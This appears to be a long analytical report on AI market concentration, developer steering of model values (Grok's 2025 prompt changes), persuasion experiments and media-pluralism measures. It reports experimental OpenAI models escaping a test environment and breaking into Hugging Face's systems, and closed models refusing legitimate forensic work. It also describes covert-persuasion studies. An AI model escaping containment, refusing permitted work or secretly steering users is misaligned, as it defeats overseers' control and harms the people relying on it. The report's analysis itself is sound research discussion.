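# Independently trained AI models: does having many developers protect society or endanger it?

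## Developers, models and the argument for plurality

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use these models to answer questions, write software and get advice. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users of its assistant, ChatGPT, in September 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). A handful of companies train the models that most users rely on. In training them, the companies determine, partly on purpose and partly by accident, how the models handle politics, religion, history and questions of right and wrong.

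Some writers conclude that society needs many independent AI developers for much the same reason it needs many newspaper owners. Others reply that each new developer puts dangerous capabilities into more hands and gives existing developers a reason to hurry. The dispute concerns models that separate organisations train independently, without copying one another's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) or outputs. Independence is a matter of degree, because developers collect much of the same text from the web and some train one model on the answers of another (distillation).

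### Where a model's values come from

A model's "values" here are regularities in its output: which requests it refuses, which considerations it raises unasked, and which side of a disputed question it treats as the default. This definition applies whether or not a model has convictions in any deeper sense.

Developers begin with general training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words. After each prediction, the developer adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment slightly more likely. The resulting base model can continue a sermon or a party manifesto with equal fluency. It has no single outlook, though it leans toward whatever is most common in its training text. Even at this stage, the developer chooses which languages to collect, which websites to drop and which sources to repeat.

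Later training turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formula, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then adjusts the assistant until it produces high-scoring answers. Raters follow the developer's instructions, so if those instructions favor a cautious survey of opinion over a plain verdict, the assistant will tend to survey opinion on millions of questions that no rater saw.

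Developers also write documents describing how they want a model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They can use such a document in training by having a model grade draft answers against its rules, with these grades replacing many separate human judgements. Publishing the document also lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised, although the developer can still train on unpublished criteria.

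The last influence comes at deployment. Before the user's first message, the developer, or a company that has built a product on the model, inserts instructions known as a system prompt, which users normally do not see. Writing one costs almost nothing and does not change the model's weights. It takes effect within minutes, and its author can withdraw it the next day. Training is slower and more expensive, but its effects stay in the weights and apply wherever the model is used.

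### Ten products, two models

This report distinguishes between developers, models and products, which people often confuse in everyday speech. A developer is an organisation that trains a model and sets its behaviour. A product is what people use, such as a phone app, and the company that offers it may never have trained a model.

Suppose the people of one town use ten AI products, including a homework tutor, a bank's help desk, a symptom checker and a tool for drafting letters. Seven of the companies send every question to model A, and three have downloaded model B and run it themselves. Residents see ten products with different names and tones of voice. If A's developer retrains it to avoid criticising a particular government, seven of those products change together, and the companies selling them may not know why. Each company can write its own system prompt, but the model's training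 limits what a prompt can change.

Cursor, an American programming tool, for example, is built on a Chinese model, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), which reports on a survey of US companies by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The survey also found that only 10% of those who build with AI gave their models any further training in 2026, up from 6% the year before. Most products therefore inherit whatever the developer trained into the model. The developer's later decisions affect them too. When OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

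In the example, A is a closed model, which customers can reach only through the developer's service or a licensed host. B is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, run them and modify them. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, a company that signed a public letter in favour of open weights, compares the difference to renting and owning. An owner can keep an old version when the developer changes course, and can retrain the model to remove a slant. The developer cannot recall released weights. "Open-weight" is also a looser standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI, so even an owner of B can only partly trace where its leanings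 came from.

### What "value capture" means

Value capture here means that one or a few parties decide which values and viewpoints widely used AI models express, without the consent of those affected. The deciding party could be the developing company, a controlling shareholder, a government pressuring the company's management, a faction of employees or an intruder. The definition excludes a church that offers its members an openly religious assistant, because they consent to it. It also excludes a slant that models picked up from the training text without anyone choosing it, though such a slant may do harm.

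Business writers use the same two words to mean the share of the economic value a firm creates that it keeps as revenue. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, a developer that gives away its model's weights may earn almost nothing from them, even though everyone who downloads the model also gets the developer's choices about what it will discuss.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" in a third sense. In his work, it happens when a person's own rich and hard-to-state values give way to a simplified version that an institution or device supplies, usually as a number. For example, someone takes up walking for health and pleasure, buys a step counter, and ends up caring about the count. An assistant that half the world consults might well have that effect, but the definition used here concerns what models express and does not require it. Whether people's own values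 then change is a separate question, and part of the argument for plurality depends on the answer.

### The market at the end of 2026

Three American companies lead among closed models: OpenAI with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini and Anthropic with Claude. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). They trail the closed leaders by some months. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the capability index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four.

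Estimates of how much each company's models are used depend heavily on what is counted. Momentic, a marketing agency, uses data from the analytics firm Similarweb on visits to seven chatbot websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count that also includes mobile apps. Belfiore (2026), in *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*, gives figures from Statcounter, which measures how often chatbots send people to other websites. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives Menlo's estimates of what businesses spend on direct access to models.

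| What is counted | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Website and app sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
| Referrals to other sites, September 2026 | 80.5% | 10.9% | 0.95% | Belfiore |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | 31% | 9% | 55% | 岳 |

The first two rows both use Similarweb data, and apps account for most of the gap. ChatGPT's website drew about 6 billion visits a month, while Graphite, a marketing firm, put its combined web and app sessions at 61 billion, so roughly nine sessions in ten must come from the app. That may exaggerate the difference, because a web visit ends only after half an hour of inactivity, while several quick glances at a phone can count as separate sessions. In an earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, Graphite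 said it had no independent data to check the app figures against. App counts also differ. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the analytics firm Apptopia that gave Gemini 25.2% of the app market early in the year and Elon Musk's Grok 15.2%, whereas Graphite found no rival at even 10%. Momentic leaves out Meta's assistant, which is built into Meta's other apps, and the big Chinese-language assistants such as Doubao.

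Almost all of these numbers come from parties with an interest in the subject. Graphite's chief executive states in his study that he gains financially if people believe AI is large and growing. Similarweb sells tools for tracking AI traffic, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first in Menlo's table, and the web page for Menlo's *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners".

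Open-weight models had 19% of US companies' usage in Menlo's survey but only 4% of their spending, because they cost so much less. An earlier academic estimate, cited by Brookings, similarly gave closed models about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. 岳 reports that 89% of US companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, and 61% to Kimi alone. Open-weight models look much stronger in Mozilla's evidence, which shows that they were eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August. Seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter is a marketplace for customers who want to shop around among models, so its figures will overstate how much other customers shop around.

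The consumer rows of the table matter most for value capture, because much of the business money buys programming. By November, automated agents sent 79% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). A program that calls a model to repair a database does not form opinions that the model could influence. Outside China, one company therefore probably holds between 55% and 80% of the conversations in which it could influence what people think. Whether competition authorities would call that "concentrated" depends on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the market shares.

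### From the press to AI

In *Steering Responsible AI* (2023), Stefaan Verhulst made one of the first full comparisons between a plurality of AI systems and a free press. He starts from what the critic Nora Khan calls the "fallacy of neutrality". AI systems are not neutral, because the people who design and train them bring a perspective. Media policy had faced the same problem. No newspaper or broadcaster could be neutral, and when owners merged, one way of framing events could crowd out the rest. Governments protected variety with ownership limits, public funding for outlets the market would not support, and quotas for domestic programmes. Verhulst proposes "algorithmic pluralism" for the same reason, arguing that people should be able to choose among systems with different and openly acknowledged biases.

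He acknowledges several risks. Users may never look beyond the default, or may pick whatever confirms what they already think. Many do not understand the options. Companies that offer choice may feel excused from moderating content on their platforms. The cost of complying with pluralism rules could also favour the largest companies.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a speech that we need diverse AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press". Belshaw transcribed the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

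Neither proposal goes as far as the claim that having many separate developers protects society. Verhulst's main illustration is Bluesky, a social network whose users can switch between feeds built by outsiders, all within one company's service. Media scholars call variety within a single outlet internal pluralism and variety across separately owned outlets external pluralism, and Bluesky's feeds are closer to the internal kind. LeCun wants many partners to train one open model together, which anyone could then adapt to a particular population. The many resulting assistants would share a base, so a slant in that base would reach all of them unless someone noticed it and trained it out.

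### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, that claim needs all of the following:

1. Developers can steer what their models say.
2. Steering changes what people believe or do.
3. People can notice the steering and turn to another model.
4. The other models differ in the relevant respect.
5. Extra developers prevent more harm than they add.

Without the first two premises, a monopoly over AI models might be bad for prices but would not threaten anyone's convictions. It follows from how training works that developers can steer their models in some way. Experiments are needed to determine how precisely they can do so and how far users' views shift as a result.

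Steering probably persuades few people if everybody spots it, but steering subtle enough to persuade may go unnoticed, in which case more rival models would not help. The argument for plurality works best if a few people, such as journalists or researchers comparing models side by side, can detect what ordinary users miss and tell them. Users do switch models once they have a reason. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) links a jump in Claude's share in March 2026 to a "QuitGPT" wave, and Momentic reports that visits to Claude's website rose 111% that month. But a boycott needs a public grievance, and this one had little effect on ChatGPT, whose website drew between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in every month from July 2025 to October 2026, by Momentic's count.

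Plurality might do some good even if nobody noticed that a developer had been captured, because the party that captured it would reach only that developer's users. This limit offers little protection where one assistant accounts for four-fifths of use.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates a relevant difference between models. Experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kostanyan, the leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards misclassified the forensic work as hacking. The company then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Switching between the closed models would not have helped, because their developers had all made the same choice, but GLM-5.2's developer had made a different one. A refusal is also about the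 easiest kind of steering to notice, whereas users can easily miss that an answer leaves out one side of a dispute.

Opponents of plurality can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Their strongest argument is that the worst developer alone can cause the gravest harms, even if the benefits depend on how developers behave together. If nine developers guard models that could help someone make a pathogen and a tenth publishes the weights of its own, the other nine's precautions will not stop people from misusing it, and no one can take the weights back. Attackers can use, on the same terms, the model that processed Hugging Face's logs without refusing. The press analogy omits what makes AI dangerous, because even a bad newspaper has no comparable way to harm people who never read it. Competition adds to the danger because a developer that pauses to test its model falls behind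 one that does not. A regulator can also watch three companies more closely than thirty. The public may not get much variety in return for the extra danger, because developers that train on much the same text, and sometimes on one another's outputs, may end up with models that have similar leanings.

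## Whether a developer can steer its users, and whether they would notice

The clearest evidence that a developer can steer its model comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which changed the behaviour of its assistant Grok several times in 2025. Much of this was visible to the public, because Grok answers questions on Musk's social network X, where anyone can read the replies, and users could inspect its system prompt.

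### Grok in 2025

In February, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, saying they had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin reasonably thought this showed the value of open prompts. If xAI had hidden both the prompt and the reasoning, users would have seen only an answer that left out two names.

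The next change was much cruder. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Asked about a pitcher's pay, it did not mention baseball, but it did note that South African courts had called the genocide story "imagined", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The person who wrote the instruction could make Grok raise the subject but had much less control over what it said about it. The next day, xAI announced that the person had got around its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for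 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on but did not name anyone.

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved. That weekend, xAI told it to assume that viewpoints from the media "are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon complained that it leaned to the right. In one answer, quoted by Fortune (2025), Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies that evening. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".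 According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI later said that a software update late on 7 July had revived a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

A system prompt evidently lets a developer change a model's behavior quickly but not precisely. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours failing to solve the problem with the prompt, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces the post.

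Meanwhile xAI was also shifting Grok's ordinary political answers, which took longer to establish. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that Times reporters put 41 political questions from a survey organisation to Grok under each of the system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that one answer changed after Musk complained about it directly. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Musk said he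 would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates.

So a developer can steer its model's politics, though not very precisely if it only edits the prompt. Individual users suspected the July tilt within days, but a few screenshots are weak evidence, and the Times analysis did not appear until about the start of September. The reporters also needed to be able to rerun the old prompts. If a developer instead retrained the weights and withdrew the earlier version, outsiders could compare the new model only with answers that someone had saved from the old one.

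### When the pressure comes from a government

In China the state sets the same limits for all developers. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets out a test for this. A developer assembles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also assembles at least 500 questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

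These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. But refusals that a Chinese developer trains into an open-weight model also affect users abroad.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that limits US federal agencies to buying language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vendors that break the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government moved in December to make vendors measure political bias before they can sell to it.

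The American order is much milder than the Chinese rules. It does not govern what companies sell to the public, and a vendor can meet part of the neutrality standard by disclosing its system prompt and test results. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to apply the government's idea of neutrality to all its customers.

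A tenth developer in the same country adds little protection against this kind of pressure, because it faces the same rules and the same large customer from the day it opens. Developers outside that government's reach add more. Having many developers could therefore protect people from a rogue owner without protecting them from their own government.

### What a single conversation can do

Steering matters little if it doesn't change people's opinions. In most experiments that test whether it does, a participant rates a political statement from 0 to 100, chats with a model that researchers have told to argue for it, and then rates it again. The researchers compare the result with that of a control group that had no such conversation.

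In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by about 9. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

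Models were more persuasive when they offered facts, or claims that sounded like facts. A prompt telling them to supply information and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the simple prompt. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

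The information prompt made the March version of GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other prompts. But false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

A developer controls its model's later training, which outsiders cannot easily inspect, so these results favour whoever owns a popular model, whether the developer is large or small. The researchers raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, by having a second program choose the most persuasive of twelve draft replies at every turn. Having more developers means more potential persuaders as well as more alternatives.

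*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 4.6 points. The advantage seems to come from how much text the AI can produce, since it disappeared against coached debaters once the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

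In all of these studies the model argued openly for a position. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came closer to value capture by giving the chatbot a slant without telling participants. The 299 American participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, advised them. Democrats who consulted a conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted a liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The biased and neutral versions used much the same persuasive techniques but put forward different considerations, such as the safety of citizens or help for the vulnerable, and a newspaper's slant often works the same way.

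Those are large shifts for a few minutes of chat, but the sample was small and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards. They also required everybody to consult the model before making a final decision.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much of AI's persuasive effect remains when people don't have to talk about politics, as they do in a paid survey. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used the unmodified assistant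 for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

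The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news items and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity explains only part of the weak effect. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one, and a passing remark in an answer about household budgets is easy to ignore.

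A smaller test within the same study is less reassuring. Before the main phase, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had prompted to take a favourable view with some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can therefore work fairly well once people are already discussing the subject. The low figure for basic income may be a poor guide to the effect on questions that users raise themselves.

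Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. Someone who has ten conversations a week would, on average, touch on one of these subjects about once every two weeks. A few politically engaged people probably account for many of these conversations, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

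The experiment's estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so real users might be harder to influence. But they changed only the system prompt and kept it restrained, whereas a developer could train a model to persuade and use it for years. If half of a country's voters used the same slanted assistant and the 1-point estimate were right, support for the policy across the electorate would shift by half a point, enough to decide only a few votes. On this evidence, fears that a developer could quietly remake public opinion look exaggerated, at least for a single political issue and a change of prompt.

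### Who notices

Participants in the hidden-persuasion group did notice something. On a five-point scale, they rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. Velez and colleagues think this makes hidden persuasion commercially risky for developers. But these average differences are tiny, and probably few participants could have explained what was wrong. They also trusted the assistant no less than the control group did.

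Noticing a chatbot's bias does not necessarily protect users from it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and their answers seem to have shifted about as much as the others'. The researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People are also poor at spotting the false claims that persuasive models produce. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

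Slant is particularly hard to notice when one agrees with it. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that readers of media text detected biased statements less accurately when the statements matched their own politics. If the same is true of chatbots, a slanted assistant will get the fewest complaints from users who like its slant. People can judge an answer's politics when a researcher asks them to. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI answers, and liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. But an ordinary user sees only one answer and has little reason to wonder what another model would have said.

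Warnings from others work better, but they only partly reduce persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Some of them first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party, reduced persuasion by 28%. Of the participants who read this version, 22% abandoned their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who read no warning. Those who read it also wrote more and argued back more.

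This gives some support to the idea that a few journalists or researchers could detect a slant on everyone's behalf, though even the strongest warning left nearly three-quarters of the effect in place. But ChatGPT was under instructions to stay truthful and was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made good arguments less persuasive. A company or politician could discredit an accurate rival in the same way.

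### Who leaves

Most people still have other news sources to compare an assistant with. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 5,397 adults by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. In the past month, 21% had used AI to get news, including 37% of those aged 25 to 34, and 13% of all adults had used ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covers 48 markets, had put weekly use of chatbots for news at 7%. But 77% of the adults in Ofcom's survey had used the BBC and 39% had used Facebook, so an assistant that misreported a big story would contradict what many of its users had already heard. People have much less to check an assistant against when they ask it how to handle a quarrel with a parent or whether a charity deserves money.

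Fewer people are likely to check one assistant against another. Traffic shares do not measure how many do, because someone who uses ChatGPT daily and Claude once a month counts towards both. The search market suggests that many people will stay with the default. A US federal court found in 2024 that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Bing is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser and received about 80% of searches there, but it has a small share elsewhere. Some Edge users may have chosen the browser because they like Microsoft's products, but probably not most of them. An assistant that comes with a phone or a word processor has the same advantage.

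Assistants also accumulate knowledge of their users, more visibly than search engines did. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already had an assistant to get a "handoff document" from it describing their preferences, so that the new assistant would not have to start from nothing. Such a document makes switching easier than it sounds, but few people will go to the trouble without a reason. During the first four weeks, before the new assistant began arguing about basic income, participants' trust in it rose slightly as they got used to it.

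Scandal does not reliably drive users away either. About half a year after the "MechaHitler" posts, Apptopia still put Grok's share of the app market at 15.2%. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute the "QuitGPT" campaign, which coincided with a surge in visits to Claude in 2026, to anger over political donations by AI companies and their executives, so it is weak evidence of whether people would leave over slanted answers. In the basic-income experiment, participants exposed to hidden persuasion were 0.14 points less inclined, on a five-point scale, to keep using the assistant. They sent about as many messages as the control group, but they were paid for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay.

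Users can therefore catch a crude change, such as the one in May 2025, by reading the answers and posting about them, without any special safeguard. To detect a slight, consistent slant, someone has to ask the same questions every week, keep the answers and publish the differences. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind, arguing that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text. Their experiment suggests how a developer might evade a simple audit. The assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor who averaged its answers across users could have found little overall lean. To catch this, auditors would need accounts with different histories and opinions.

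Auditors can use rival models as a baseline. If one assistant omits an argument that four others include, comparing their answers exposes the omission. The comparison won't help if all five omit the argument, whether because a government required it or because they were trained on the same material.

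## How media concentration is measured, and what the measures show for AI

The number of assistants on the market is a poor measure of plurality, because several of them may omit the same argument. Regulators have had the same difficulty measuring plurality among newspapers and broadcasters. Scholars have helped them by distinguishing three kinds of pluralism and devising several measures of concentration, which can produce very different results for the same market.

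### Three kinds of pluralism

Fifty newspapers with fifty owners have plenty of external pluralism, or variety across separately owned outlets, even if they all take their foreign news from one agency. Their readers then all get the same account of foreign events, including any slant the agency gives it. Separate ownership still helps, because each owner can drop the agency if someone notices that it has become a mouthpiece.

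A public broadcaster with no competitors can offer much internal pluralism, or variety within a single outlet, by giving airtime to every party and to critics of them all. Its viewers may hear more opinions than people who each read only one of fifty partisan newspapers. But this variety lasts only as long as the people who control the broadcaster allow it. The same is true of an AI model that sets out several sides of a dispute, because its developer can retrain it.

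Exposure diversity is the range of viewpoints people encounter, as opposed to the range available to them. Someone who reads only one of a city's hundred news sites gets very little exposure diversity, however varied the sites' owners are. Governments find it the hardest kind of diversity to promote because it depends on what people choose to read.

European law first sought internal pluralism in public broadcasting, then external pluralism once governments opened the market to private companies, according to *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for the Council of Europe. In both periods the worry was too few voices. The internet has ended the shortage of channels, but a few platforms now decide which outlets people see. Some scholars want those platforms to make exposure diversity a goal of their ranking systems.

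Generative AI makes the concept even harder to apply. A search engine sends people to articles, whereas an assistant writes its own summary, and many users don't read further. If the summary draws on thirty independent outlets, external pluralism is intact, but one company's model selects what to keep from each. Answers also vary from user to user. Brogi and Albanesi call this the "audience of one" and fear that people will no longer have a shared set of reports to argue about.

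Brogi and Albanesi propose judging online pluralism by the quantity of media, the competitiveness of the markets (including those for platforms and AI), the quality of the information and how people use it. Quality is the most contentious of these, because somebody has to decide which information is good. They warn against undue interference with legitimate speech.

### From market shares to an effective number

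The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares, which gives large suppliers extra weight. If four assistants have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by this figure gives an effective number of suppliers of 3.3, meaning the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal suppliers.

Now suppose that the two smallest assistants run on the largest one's model. The four companies are still separate, so the index calculated by company is still 3,000. Counting by developer gives shares of 70% and 30%, an index of 4,900 + 900 = 5,800, and an effective number of 1.7. This effective number is nearly half lower than the one calculated by company, although no company has bought another.

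Published measures of concentration in AI range from a crowded market to near monopoly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between organisations and finds 27.6 effective suppliers of models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, where the largest supplier has 19%. In the market for running models on customers' behalf, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The market shares that EconoTimes, Momentic and Menlo Ventures report imply much higher index values.

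| What is counted | HHI | Effective number | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sessions, web and app, September 2026 | at least 6,560 | about 1.5 | EconoTimes |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 | about 4,080 | 2.5 | Menlo Ventures |
| Chatbot website visits, October 2026 | about 3,970 | 2.5 | Momentic |
| Services that run models for customers, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
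| Usage on OpenRouter, 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Business relationships, 2026 | about 360 | 27.6 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |

The figures differ mostly because the sources count different things. The last row gives every relationship equal weight, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* acknowledges that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The two chatbot rows, which matter most for value capture, give between 1.5 and 2.5 effective developers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* classes an index of 2,086 as "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. US authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023.

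Use may be becoming less concentrated. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported a more even split in June, and Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, describes a Similarweb report that found the market fragmenting as it grew. Concentration also depends on the task. On OpenRouter in 2025, a few commercial developers dominated translation, programming, law and health, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Someone with a question about an illness may therefore have less choice than the overall figures suggest.

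### Counting options and counting attention

The HHI shows how far a few suppliers dominate a market, but small suppliers barely affect it. The economist Eli Noam thought this was a mistake for media, because people benefit from having alternatives even if few use them. The Noam index divides the HHI by the square root of the number of "voices", which he defines as companies with at least 1% of the market. The four assistants score 3,000/√4, or 1,500. If ten assistants with 1% each replace the one with 10%, the HHI barely moves, from 3,000 to 2,910, while the Noam index falls by almost half, to about 807.

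That improvement is real only if the new voices are independent. In Noam (2016), *Analysis of Media Concentration*, China has 62 voices if each media organisation counts separately, more than any of the other 29 countries. If the state counts as one voice, China has fewer than 20, the lowest total. Ten new assistants built on a single model would distort the index in the same way. Noam concedes that counting voices does not measure political perspective. He assumes that new perspectives emerge as options increase, and cites the arrival of Fox News and MSNBC after cable television expanded in the United States.

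Regulators often settle for a simpler measure. Carlini explains that the Media Pluralism Monitor, a European project that rates risks to pluralism, uses the combined share of the four largest companies because most countries lack the data for anything better. It rates a sector as high risk when that share exceeds 60%. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the four largest companies had 81% of the market for running AI models in early 2026.

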